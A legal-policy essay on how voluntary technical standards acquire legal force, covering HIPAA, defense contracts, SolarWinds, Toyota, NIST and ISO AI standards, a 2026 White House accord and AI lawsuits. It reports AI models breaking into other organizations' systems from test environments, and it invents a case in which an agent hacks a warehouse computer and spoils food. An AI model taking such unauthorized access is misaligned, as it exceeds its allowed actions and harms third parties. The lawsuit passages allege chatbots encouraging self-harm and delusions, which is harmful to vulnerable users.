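*Public Law 116-321* (2021) rewards organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy and security of health data, for having "recognized security practices" in place. The Department of Health and Human Services must consider those practices when it decides on fines, audits and other remedies. The organization must have had them for at least the previous 12 months, so it can't adopt them after a breach and ask for credit.

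According to Troutman Pepper (2022), the practices that count include standards and guidelines that NIST developed under a section of its governing statute, including the Cybersecurity Framework, and approaches developed under a 2015 cybersecurity law. Other programs qualify if they address cybersecurity and have a basis in other statutes. The organization chooses which of these to use.

The law can reduce penalties for organizations that follow the guidance, but it gives the department no power to increase fines and creates no liability for choosing not to adopt the practices (Holland & Knight, 2021). Covington's *HITECH Amendment Provides Some Protection for Covered Entities and Business Associates* (2021) says the law is not a "complete safe harbor", unlike the defenses to data-breach lawsuits that some states have enacted.

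A reduced fine is probably the easiest kind of legal weight to justify for a process standard, because officials can base the reduction on how seriously an organization used the framework without deciding whether it "complied". A jury, by contrast, has to decide yes or no whether the organization breached its duty of care.

### When a contract makes the standard compulsory

NIST's Special Publication 800-171, first issued in June 2015, sets out security requirements for organizations outside the government that hold sensitive but unclassified federal information. NIST can't compel anyone to follow it, but the Defense Department put it into contracts and gave contractors until the end of 2017 to implement it. The version in those contracts had 110 requirements.

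The government enforces these promises through the False Claims Act, which punishes people who knowingly make false claims for federal money. Damages can be three times the government's loss, and a whistleblower who brings the case can collect a share.

The settlement with MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, shows how precise the evidence in such a case can be. Contractors score themselves on a scale from −203 to 110. In January 2021 the company reported a score of 104, but in July 2022 an outside consultant told it that the true figure was −142. It did not correct its score until June 2023, three months after the government served a subpoena, and in March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million. In May 2025, the defense company Raytheon and a firm that had bought part of its business agreed to pay $8.4 million over similar allegations, and Georgia Tech's research corporation settled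 for $875,000 that September.

In these cases, the government had only to compare what the contractor promised with what it did. It did not have to prove that a hacker had stolen anything or that a reasonable contractor would have done more. The standard therefore has far more force than it would in a negligence trial, but the settlements are weak evidence of what reasonable care requires, because a contractor might break its contract by omitting a measure that most careful companies would consider unnecessary.

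### SolarWinds and a public promise

A company can also give a voluntary standard some legal force by telling the public that it follows it. SolarWinds, a Texas software company, said in a security statement on its website that it followed NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. In December 2020 the public learned that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to the company's software, which many government agencies used. The US government linked the hackers to Russian intelligence.

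The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. It alleged that the website statement was false and that the company's internal assessments had found serious gaps. SolarWinds answered that the framework is a tool for evaluating security, so a company can follow it and still rate its own security as poor. This argument is consistent with what FTC staff had written seven years earlier. But an investor who reads that a company follows a national security framework will probably assume its security is good.

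In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claim over the website statement continue. He focused on what the statement said about passwords and access controls, which is easier to check than a general claim to follow a framework. The SEC dropped the whole case in November 2025, before trial, and cannot sue again over the same claims. No court decided what a company promises when it says it follows the framework.

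Wyndham had faced a similar accusation because its privacy policy told customers that it protected their information with "industry standard practices". A company that makes no public claims avoids this risk, but customers and investors increasingly ask for such claims.

### The source code of a Toyota Camry

In a car software case, a jury heard evidence about a published set of coding rules that no regulator had required. In September 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway in her 2005 Toyota Camry when, by her account, the car sped up and would not stop. It hit an embankment, badly injuring Bookout and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Bookout and Schwarz's family blamed the software that controlled the throttle. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal.

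The plaintiffs' main software expert, Michael Barr, had studied Toyota's source code under tight security. He told the jury that memory corruption could stop one of the program's tasks, leaving the throttle open while the safety checks failed to respond. Such a failure would leave no clear trace after the crash, so the plaintiffs also needed to persuade the jury that the code was bad enough to make the failure likely.

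Part of their evidence came from MISRA C, a set of rules for writing safer programs in the C language. A British association of vehicle and software companies published it in 1998 and revised it in 2004. A typical rule bans a programming technique that is valid in C but tends to cause errors. Carmakers had no legal duty to follow these rules. Barr testified that Toyota's code broke the 2004 rules more than 80,000 times. He also said that Toyota's own coding rules included only 11 of the MISRA rules, and that the code violated five of those.

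The large number of violations is limited evidence of carelessness, because one bad habit can produce thousands of them, many harmless. Programmers had also probably written some of the code before the 2004 edition appeared. The five broken company rules may be better evidence, because Toyota had accepted those rules itself. Neither figure shows that a particular line of code caused the crash. In 2011, a federal investigation assisted by NASA engineers found no electronic cause for sudden acceleration in Toyotas, although it did not prove that one was impossible.

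In October 2013 the jury found for the plaintiffs and awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and Schwarz's family. It also found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard for the rights of others, which allowed the jury to consider punitive damages. Toyota settled before it could do so, so there was no appeal and no higher court ruled on how the experts had used MISRA C. The jurors also heard about flaws in the software's design and skid marks on the road, so nobody can say how much the coding rules contributed to the verdict.

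### From publication to legal force

The time it took for these documents to matter varied a great deal.

| Document | Published | Legal or official use | Years | Through whom | Kind of document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANSI crane code | 1968 | 1973 citation | 5 | OSHA | Specific actions |
| FTC security guidebook | 2007 | 2015 ruling | 8 | Federal appeals court | Checklist of practices |
| CIS Controls | 2009 (early version) | 2016 report | 7 | State attorney general | Specific measures |
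| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | 2014 | 2021 health-data law | 7 | Congress | Process standard |
| NIST SP 800-171 | 2015 | 2017 contract deadline | 2 | Defense Department | Specific requirements |
| MISRA C | 1998 | 2013 trial | 15 | Plaintiffs' experts | Coding rules |

Standards gained legal weight fastest when the government was the customer, because it could write them into a contract without waiting for an accident. A private lawsuit took longest because someone first had to be hurt, and the Toyota case then took six years to go from the crash to a verdict. These intervals cover only standards that did gain legal weight, so they are a poor guide to how likely a new standard is to do so.

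None of the six is mainly a performance standard. NIST's framework, the purest process standard among them, has been the hardest to use against a company. The others mostly prescribe actions, and an outsider can often check whether people took them, for example by finding that the engine was running or that the contractor's score was −142. Such evidence is easy to present but does little to show how much safer the precaution made anyone, which is why the government lost in *Betten*.

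Hurwitz and Lu suspect that standards usually become legally relevant late in a technology's development, after engineers have agreed on good practice or accidents have exposed bad practice. They consider the early attention to AI standards historically unusual. SP 800-171 acquired legal force within two years, but it was written after decades of experience with computer break-ins.

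## What AI testing standards say and what they could prove

The main documents on AI testing date from 2023 and 2024, and their writers had much less experience to draw on than people who write rules about cranes or passwords. Most describe how a company should organize its work on risk, so a lawyer who wants to show that a developer skipped a necessary test will find only a few sentences to quote, and will probably also need evidence of what other developers do.

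### What NIST recommends

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is "intended to be voluntary", and organizations of any size can use it. It divides risk management into four functions. *Govern* covers policies, responsibilities and culture. *Map* covers working out how people will use a system and what could go wrong. *Measure* covers testing and monitoring, and *manage* covers responding to the risks.

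NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) gives its clearest statement on testing under Measure: "AI systems should be tested before their deployment and regularly while in operation." A company that released a model without any testing would fall short of this. But nearly every developer tests something, so the parties to a lawsuit will usually argue about a particular test, and the more detailed recommendations leave the choice of tests to the company.

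| Item | What NIST recommends | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.1 | Start with the most significant risks, and document any that the company will not or cannot measure | Which risks are most significant |
| Measure 1.3 | Involve independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system | Whether to bring in outsiders |
| Measure 2.3 | Demonstrate performance in conditions similar to real use | How similar is similar enough |
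| Measure 2.6 | Demonstrate that the system is safe, can fail safely and stays within the company's risk tolerance | How much risk to tolerate |
| Measure 2.13 | Evaluate whether the tests themselves are effective | How to evaluate them |

The limit in Measure 2.6 is an organization's "risk tolerance", meaning how much risk it is ready to bear. NIST does not set that limit, even though the measure looks like a performance standard. Where no other guideline exists, NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) tells organizations to "define reasonable risk tolerance", which does not help a juror decide what was reasonable.

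A defense lawyer could also point out that, in NIST's words, the recommended actions "do not constitute a checklist". The plaintiff's lawyer could cite NIST's statement that if a system presents an unacceptable risk, such as a catastrophic one, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organization can manage it. An expert witness might describe Measure as firmly as the privacy group EPIC does in *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, which presents it as a call for regular testing of safety, security, fairness and several other qualities.

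NIST's online Playbook, a companion to the framework, is more concrete. Its suggestions for safety testing, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Measure 2.6*, include stress tests beyond a system's known limits and tests under conditions like those of past incidents and near misses. The suggestion about past incidents may matter a lot after 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems from test environments, and that Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. A developer that never tested for this behavior afterwards would have trouble explaining why. However, the Playbook lets each organization choose its own tests and acceptable limits.

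In 2024 NIST added the Generative AI Profile, which applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It comes closest to describing the tests that leading developers run. It suggests that organizations set policies for internal and external evaluations of "risk-relevant capabilities" and the strength of safety measures, before and after deployment (reproduced by the Secure Controls Framework). It also suggests avoiding judgments about a system's capabilities based on narrow, unsystematic assessments (copied in myctrl.tools' *Measure 2*). But these suggestions don't specify which capabilities to test, how long to spend or what result is good enough.

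NIST planned to formally review the framework by 2028 and now says on its website that a revision is in progress, so lawyers will have to check which version existed when a developer released its model.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, works on testing more directly. It published a second draft of guidance on the misuse of powerful models in January 2025 and a draft on automated benchmark tests in January 2026. The benchmark draft covers how to choose, run and report a test, but does not set a score at which a model is safe to release. A draft is weaker evidence of agreement than a finished document, but it can show that a method existed and that a developer could have read about it.

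### What the international standards require

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, uses firmer language because companies can seek certification to it. To be certified, a company must assess its AI risks, decide how to treat them, consider the effects on people, keep records and audit itself. An annex lists controls, including one on testing that requires the company to define and document how it will verify and validate its AI systems, and to set criteria for doing so. The company may leave out a control if it justifies the omission in writing. The standard does not name a test that every model must pass.

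An outside auditor checks the company's management system, not the safety of a particular model, and the certificate applies only within a stated scope. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold certificates for particular services. A jury might learn very little from a cloud service's certificate about how the company trained its newest model.

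ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, adapts ISO's general guidance on risk management to AI. It contains only recommendations, so a company cannot be certified to it. An expert could use it to explain how a careful organization identifies a risk and chooses a response, but would need another source to show which test to use.

Some newer certificates involve more testing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that includes technical tests and quarterly retesting. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance, so she would benefit if this market grew. Still, a certificate based on how an agent behaved last quarter would be more direct evidence of whether the agent was safe than one based on the company's procedures.

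### What developers do

Since the documents leave so much open, a plaintiff may have more success by pointing to industry custom. In July 2023, seven companies promised "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release" in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Eight more followed that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers also promised to publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had all published one by the end of 2025.

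Developers often publish a system card with a new model, reporting some of the tests they ran and the results. Several have also let government institutes or private evaluators test models before release. Safety cases are less established. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear operators have long had to write them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommended a safety case for every major model release, which suggests that writing one was not yet normal practice.

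Whether these testing practices amount to a custom depends on how specifically a lawyer describes them. Almost all leading developers test for dangerous capabilities before release, so a company that did no such testing would be in a weak legal position. But perhaps only two give each model 50 chances to break into another computer. The court in *Trimarco* required a custom to be well defined, and the AI practices common enough to qualify tend to be too general to settle a dispute over one missing test.

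The small number of companies also makes custom harder to rely on. Courts set no minimum number, but one reason to trust custom is that it reflects the judgment of many people. If there are six developers, one changing its mind shifts the share following a practice by 17 percentage points. Developers also hire one another's staff and read one another's system cards, so a practice that all six follow may be one company's decision that the other five copied.

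If six competitors all take a precaution, that is good evidence that it is affordable, because each of them chose to pay for it. A custom among so few firms can therefore count against a company that does less. But following the custom should carry little weight as a defense when strangers sue, for the reasons Posner gave about the barge trade.

### The White House accord

The nearest thing to an agreed practice is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of the same six companies signed on September 29, 2026. (The title refers to AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain.) Mascellino describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

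1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

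The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

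The commitments remain voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A plaintiff probably could not sue a company just for breaking it. But the accord could be quite useful as evidence, especially on whether a harm was foreseeable. A signatory can hardly claim that nobody imagined a model hacking into a stranger's computer. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that errors, misalignment or security exploits "may result in real-world consequences".

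The minimum standards due in January may matter more than the accord. Each company will write its own, and a plaintiff could ask for them in a lawsuit. A company that fell below its own minimum would be in much the same position as Toyota, whose software broke the carmaker's own coding rules. If the six sets of standards share requirements, those would be the best evidence so far of a specific custom.

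The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. These meetings would fall well short of ANSI's customary test of balance, because every participant would be a producer. Desai points to a similar gap in the auditing commitment, because the accord does not define who is qualified to audit or what makes an auditor independent. One company could order a narrow audit from a firm that had helped design its controls, another could pay for a thorough examination, and both could say they had kept the commitment.

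### Do voluntary AI standards already have legal force?

Kierans and colleagues, who work mainly in computing and philosophy, argue that "voluntary AI standards already carry legal force" through American negligence law. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. Courts judge companies by reasonable practice, not just common practice.
2. NIST's framework and its Generative AI Profile describe reasonable practice.
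3. The Profile includes a suggestion to plan how to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses an unacceptable risk.
4. Leading companies have acknowledged catastrophic risks and committed themselves to NIST's standards.
5. Many of these companies appear to have no plan for halting.

They conclude that many AI companies are already breaching a duty of care and would be liable for any damage that results from not having the plan.

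The premise about reasonable practice is sound, but *The T.J. Hooper*, the case cited to support it, shows only that a court may demand more care than an industry usually takes. The tug owners had not ignored a published standard, so Judge Hand had no reason to decide how much weight such a standard deserves.

Kierans and colleagues rely on NIST's even-handed reputation and its consultation with interested parties to show that its documents describe reasonable practice. They also have a good answer to the objection that organizations may apply the framework as suits their resources. The leading developers say the risks are serious and spend enormous sums on computing, so they have the need and the means to follow most of the framework. But NIST staff wrote it without a committee vote, and a suggested action is weaker than a requirement.

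The claim about the companies' commitments is the least convincing. As Kierans and colleagues quote it, the 2023 agreement gave the AI RMF as an example of a "forum or mechanism" through which companies can develop and adopt shared standards. The companies therefore promised to take part in shared work on standards, but did not clearly promise to carry out each action in a document that NIST published the following year.

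The claim that many companies have no plan rests on public information from 2024, and Kierans and colleagues accept that unpublished plans may exist. At least one company, Anthropic, had published something similar. In its first safety framework, in September 2023, it said it would pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. A court would have to look at each company separately and decide whether a plan would have prevented the injury, since a company that never thought its model was dangerous would not have used one.

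The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion, which Kierans and colleagues also state, that courts *may* consider the framework as evidence of reasonable practice. This is a real legal effect, but it leaves the decision to the jury.

Hurwitz and Lu are more skeptical and think AI standards are too new to define what the law requires. NIST's account supports them. In 2023 it described a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" for AI risk and warned that people can oversimplify or game the measurements. A document written under those conditions is a poor guide to which tests work.

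A standard's age matters less when the precaution is simple. A company does not need decades of accident records to see that it should decide in advance who can stop a release, and writing the plan costs very little. The halting plan is therefore a good example for Kierans and colleagues to use, even though they overstate the result. Hurwitz and Lu are more persuasive about an expensive new test whose value nobody has measured. Even then, a new document can be evidence that a developer had been told about a risk, though it takes much longer to become evidence of what most developers do.

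Kierans and colleagues also suggest that the next version of the framework require companies to document how they weighed risks against other goals. They want it to include guidance on avoiding "strategic overlooking", a phrase from research on how Japan's nuclear industry ignored uncomfortable facts before the Fukushima disaster. Jurors would still have to judge the company's decision, but they could read its reasons in the documents.

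### Why negligence may suit general-purpose models

All of this matters only if plaintiffs sue for negligence. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defense of negligence as the best main basis for liability when foundation models cause harm. Foundation models are general-purpose models trained on very large amounts of data, like those behind the main chatbots. Most earlier scholars preferred other rules, and many had narrower systems in mind, such as self-driving cars.

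One of his reasons is that negligence is flexible. The same model may answer medical questions and write software, and "reasonable care" can apply to both. Product liability may not reach a model that a company uses only internally or gives away.

Another reason is that much of a model's benefit goes to people other than its developer. Suppose a model would earn its developer $10 million, bring $50 million of benefits to everyone else and cause $20 million of harm that no reasonable precaution could prevent. Society gains $40 million. If the developer had to pay for all harm regardless of fault, it would lose $10 million and keep the model off the market. Under negligence it would not pay for harm that careful testing could not have avoided, so it would release the model. (The people harmed would then bear the $20 million themselves, which is the obvious objection.)

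Ramakrishnan proposes that courts let people recover for economic or emotional injury when a model acts much like a person committing a serious wrong. Ramakrishnan also proposes a malfunction doctrine similar to one in product liability. If a new car's brakes fail on the way home from the dealer, a jury can sometimes infer a defect even if nobody can identify the faulty part. Under Ramakrishnan's version, if a model did something that would be a crime for a human, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further proof of what the developer did wrong.

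A malfunction doctrine would make industry practice less important at the start of a case, because the plaintiff would not need an expert to say which test a careful developer would have run. The developer could presumably still use standards and its rivals' practices in its defense.

Ramakrishnan thinks lawsuits are not enough because society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models, and the threat of liability gives them a reason not to look or not to publish what they find. If so, a practice can be missing from the industry because companies were afraid of what it might reveal. He concludes that government bodies or neutral experts urgently need the power to check that developers investigate and reduce risks properly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House currently prefers lawsuits to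 new rules.

### A certified developer on trial

An invented case shows how these documents might work together. A company called Alder releases an AI agent in March 2027. Alder did not sign the White House accord, but it has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covering its model development. Two of its five competitors, Birch and Cedar, run a "boundary test", in which they give a model 50 tasks that it cannot finish without breaking into someone else's computer. They count how often it tries to break in. Both described the test in system cards in 2026. Alder spent 400 hours on other safety tests but did not run this one.

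In May, a furniture shop asks Alder's agent to find out why its deliveries are late. The agent breaks into a warehouse's computer to look for shipping records and accidentally turns off the refrigeration in another part of the building. Food worth $900,000 spoils. The warehouse's owner, who has never dealt with Alder or the shop, sues Alder for negligence.

Alder first argues that it owed the owner nothing, because nobody told the agent to break in. This argument might have some chance, since Stanciuc reports that experts quoted in the press doubt that American law covers rogue agents. Suppose the judge rejects it because everyone owes a general duty of reasonable care and developers had already reported similar break-ins. Suppose the judge also lets experts for both sides discuss the main documents.

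| Evidence | What the owner could show | What Alder could show |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF and Generative AI Profile | NIST recommended testing for risky capabilities before release | The advice is voluntary and does not name this test |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Alder had to keep records of its risks and how it treated them | An outside auditor found a working system for managing risk |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | A careful company follows up the risks it identifies | Companies have to choose which risks to treat first |
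| Rivals' system cards | The test was known and practical | Three of five competitors did not run it |
| White House accord | The industry recognized the risk of unintended hacking | Alder did not sign, and the accord does not specify a test |

None of this is decisive. Two companies out of five are too few to prove a custom, but their use of the test shows that it was feasible, much as one competitor's early use of pothole protection helped the family in *Sappington*. Alder's certificate is evidence that the company took risk seriously in general, but it does not show whether the boundary test was worth running.

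The certificate does help the owner's lawyers find better evidence. Alder keeps a register of risks as part of its certified system, and the lawyers obtain it before trial. In November 2026 an engineer listed "unauthorized access to outside systems" as a serious risk, but the space for the planned test is blank. The auditor examined only a sample of the entries and missed this one. Alder also ignored NIST's advice in Measure 1.1 to document the risks it would not measure.

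The jury then has to decide whether the test was worth its cost. Both sides accept that running it and delaying the release would have cost $600,000, that an accident of this kind could cause $40 million of harm across all possible victims, and that the chance of such an accident was 5% without the test. (The formula uses all the harm the developer risked, not only the $900,000 that this owner lost.) The owner's expert says the test would have cut the chance to 2%, saving $1.2 million in expected losses. Alder's expert says 4%, saving only $400,000. The test was worth running if it would have cut the risk by at least 1.5 percentage points. No published standard contains a figure that would help the jurors choose between the experts.

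The owner must also prove that the test would have prevented the accident. After the accident, her expert puts the same model through 200 similar tasks, and it tries to break in 14 times, or 7% of the time. If that is the true rate and each task is independent, the chance that a 50-task test would have shown at least one attempt is

1 − 0.93⁵⁰ ≈ 97%.

Alder's certified procedures required staff to fix any such behavior before release, so the jury can infer that the company would have acted on the result. If the agent had tried to break in only 0.5% of the time, the test would have had about a 22% chance of catching it. The owner would then probably have lost, however careless Alder was, because the test would more likely than not have missed the problem.

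The judge gives the jurors the usual instruction on industry standards, and they find for the owner. They give more weight to the blank space in the register than to either expert's percentages, because Alder knew about the risk and had no explanation for not testing it. They reduce the damages by 20% because the warehouse had left a default password on its computer, so Alder pays $720,000.

Another jury might have decided differently on the same evidence, and a small change in the facts would have made a verdict for Alder much more likely. Suppose the register had contained a page explaining that Alder's own tests already covered break-ins, with the results attached and signed by two reviewers who had not built the model. The page would not have changed Alder's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but it would have given the jurors a reasoned decision to consider, even if they still thought the boundary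 test was better.

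## AI lawsuits so far and the place of standards in them

Courts in real AI lawsuits have ruled on standards far less often than Alder's invented trial might suggest. One of the clearest rulings comes from a case about a car crash, and the document involved doesn't set a test for a car to pass.

### The levels of automation in Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which controlled the steering and speed but required him to supervise it. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

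Benavides' estate sued Tesla in a Florida state court in 2021, and Tesla moved the case to federal court. Angulo sued there the next year, and the court combined the two cases. By the July 2025 trial, the plaintiffs had two strict liability claims left, for defective design and failure to warn. Tesla blamed the driver. That defense had worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, but the people hurt in Key Largo were bystanders.

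Tesla wanted to show the jury SAE J3016, the scale of driving automation, on which Autopilot is level 2. The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to exclude it. They argued that Tesla had never used the standard's terms in its advertising, so using them in court to shift responsibility to the driver would be unfair.

Judge Bloom sided with Tesla in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine*. She saw no unfair prejudice and noted that the federal car safety regulator, other manufacturers and the plaintiffs' own experts used the scale.

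The ruling seems right, but J3016 proves less than Tesla might have hoped. It specifies who is supposed to watch the road at level 2, but not how hard a carmaker must work to keep that person watching, which was a large part of the dispute. J3016 also defines the "operational design domain", the conditions in which a system is designed to work. That vocabulary helped the plaintiffs too, because one of their main theories was that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to that domain.

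Bloom also had to decide whether the jury could hear about Tesla's December 2023 Autopilot recall. Under federal evidence rules, a plaintiff can't use a later safety improvement to prove fault, but can use it to show that the improvement was feasible if the defendant disputes that. Bloom admitted the recall for this purpose because Tesla was calling its technology state of the art. Tesla said it did not dispute that the software update was feasible, so the point was largely moot. AI developers update their models often, so the same argument is likely to come up when a developer adds a safety test or a filter after an accident.

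### The $243 million verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury set the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million and found Tesla 33% responsible, which made its share about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* infers that the jury accepted both main design theories, which were that Tesla failed to restrict where Autopilot worked and that it did too little to keep drivers attentive.

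Suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted data from the crash may have angered the jurors more than anything about standards. Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" conduct in the case.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it, as Carrier Management (2026) reports. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

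Standards have a larger role in the appeal than in the ruling on J3016. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other business groups, argues that Florida courts typically do not allow punitive damages against a manufacturer whose product met all applicable industry standards. WLF (2026), a legal group that also supports Tesla, makes a similar argument and emphasizes that the jury put 67% of the blame on the driver.

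The business groups' best authority is *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow a claim for punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. The court relied on Tesla's warnings and its compliance with "all industry and regulatory standards", and found no proof that Tesla knew or should have known that its level 2 features were likely to kill or seriously injure someone. A federal court applying Florida law would normally follow the decision unless it had reason to think the state's highest court would disagree.

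However, the Chamber's brief never identifies the standards that the Model S met. If J3016 is one of them, meeting it proves nothing about safety, because J3016 only classifies cars by their level of automation. Every car has a level, even one with no automation (level 0), so a correct classification can't show that the manufacturer was careful.

The Chamber also argues that the three features the plaintiffs wanted were not industry custom in 2019: a restriction on where Autopilot worked, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. But General Motors had sold a system with the first two since 2017, so Tesla was in much the same position as the tug owners whose competitor had already fitted radios. The Chamber has a stronger argument about the braking feature, which might have made cars stop suddenly for hazards that weren't there.

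Even if the Eleventh Circuit allows punitive damages, it may have to reduce them. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages. The Chamber calculates the cap from Tesla's share of those damages, which gives a maximum of about $128 million. Bloom calculated it from the full $129 million, which gives a maximum of $387 million and leaves the award intact.

J3016 has also appeared in a marketing dispute. Hurwitz and Lu discuss a class action by Tesla buyers who said the company had misled them about "Full Self-Driving". The buyers used J3016's levels of automation to help show what that name implied and how far the cars fell short of it. The Ninth Circuit has since dismantled the class, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*.

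### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known chatbot case concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. She brought product liability and negligence claims, alleging that the company had released an app that endangered children and lacked adequate protections or warnings.

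In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue. She held that the app could be a product for claims about its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. She allowed the negligence claims to proceed because the complaint plausibly alleged that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk.

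The decision did not depend on a technical standard. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so nobody yet had to prove what a careful chatbot company would have done. Hurwitz and Lu point out that this could have been difficult to prove, because the hazard was psychological and the industry was so young that a few firms could set its customs. They also ask how a court would treat safety features that a company adds after a lawsuit. Character Technologies announced new protections for minors around the time Garcia sued, and in late 2025 it stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. Under the rule that Bloom applied to Tesla's recall, Garcia could probably have used these changes to show that protections were feasible, if the company had disputed that, but not to prove fault.

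In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms.

A settlement ends a lawsuit by contract, so no judge or jury decides whether the defendant was careful, and it creates no precedent. Federal evidence rules generally bar parties from using a settlement to prove liability, so the next family can't simply tell a jury that the company paid the last one. In *Benavides*, where the plaintiffs had settled with McGee, Bloom would let Tesla mention the settlement only to challenge a witness's credibility. The company's internal documents, which could have shown other developers which precautions it had considered and rejected, may also stay confidential.

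Standards can still affect how much a company pays to settle. Suppose a family has a 50% chance of winning $20 million. Ignoring legal costs, the claim is worth about $10 million. If evidence that the company followed a respected testing standard cuts that chance to 40%, the claim is worth about $8 million. Following the standard has saved the company about $2 million, although no court has ruled on the standard and no other developer can learn from the result.

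### OpenAI's own rules in Raine

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months. Their claims included strict liability and negligence. They alleged that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but no one had intervened, and that the company had compressed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week to launch before Google.

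The most important standard in the Raines' amended complaint of October 2025 is OpenAI's own set of published rules for how its models should behave. According to the complaint, earlier rules required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm until May 2024, shortly before the GPT-4o launch, when OpenAI replaced them with an instruction to keep the conversation going. The complaint also alleges that in early 2025 OpenAI removed suicide from its list of prohibited content and told the model only to be careful in risky situations.

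Toyota had broken its own coding rules for its software, whereas the Raines allege that OpenAI loosened its rules. If they can prove it, the older rule would be good evidence that OpenAI knew about the danger and that a stricter response was practical, because the company had already adopted one. But it would not prove that the stricter rule was safer. OpenAI could argue that abruptly refusing to talk to someone in distress may also do harm, and the jury would probably need to hear from experts in suicide prevention as well as AI.

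OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safety measures. That month, plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits in California, accusing OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too hastily. Four concerned deaths by suicide. In December, the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid delusions about her. Her case is closer to *Benavides*, because she was not using the product and could not have agreed to its terms.

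### Have courts adopted the AI RMF?

In *Incentives or Obligations?*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, Fryc writes that courts already rely on the AI RMF and similar frameworks to decide the standard of care, even where no statute requires it.

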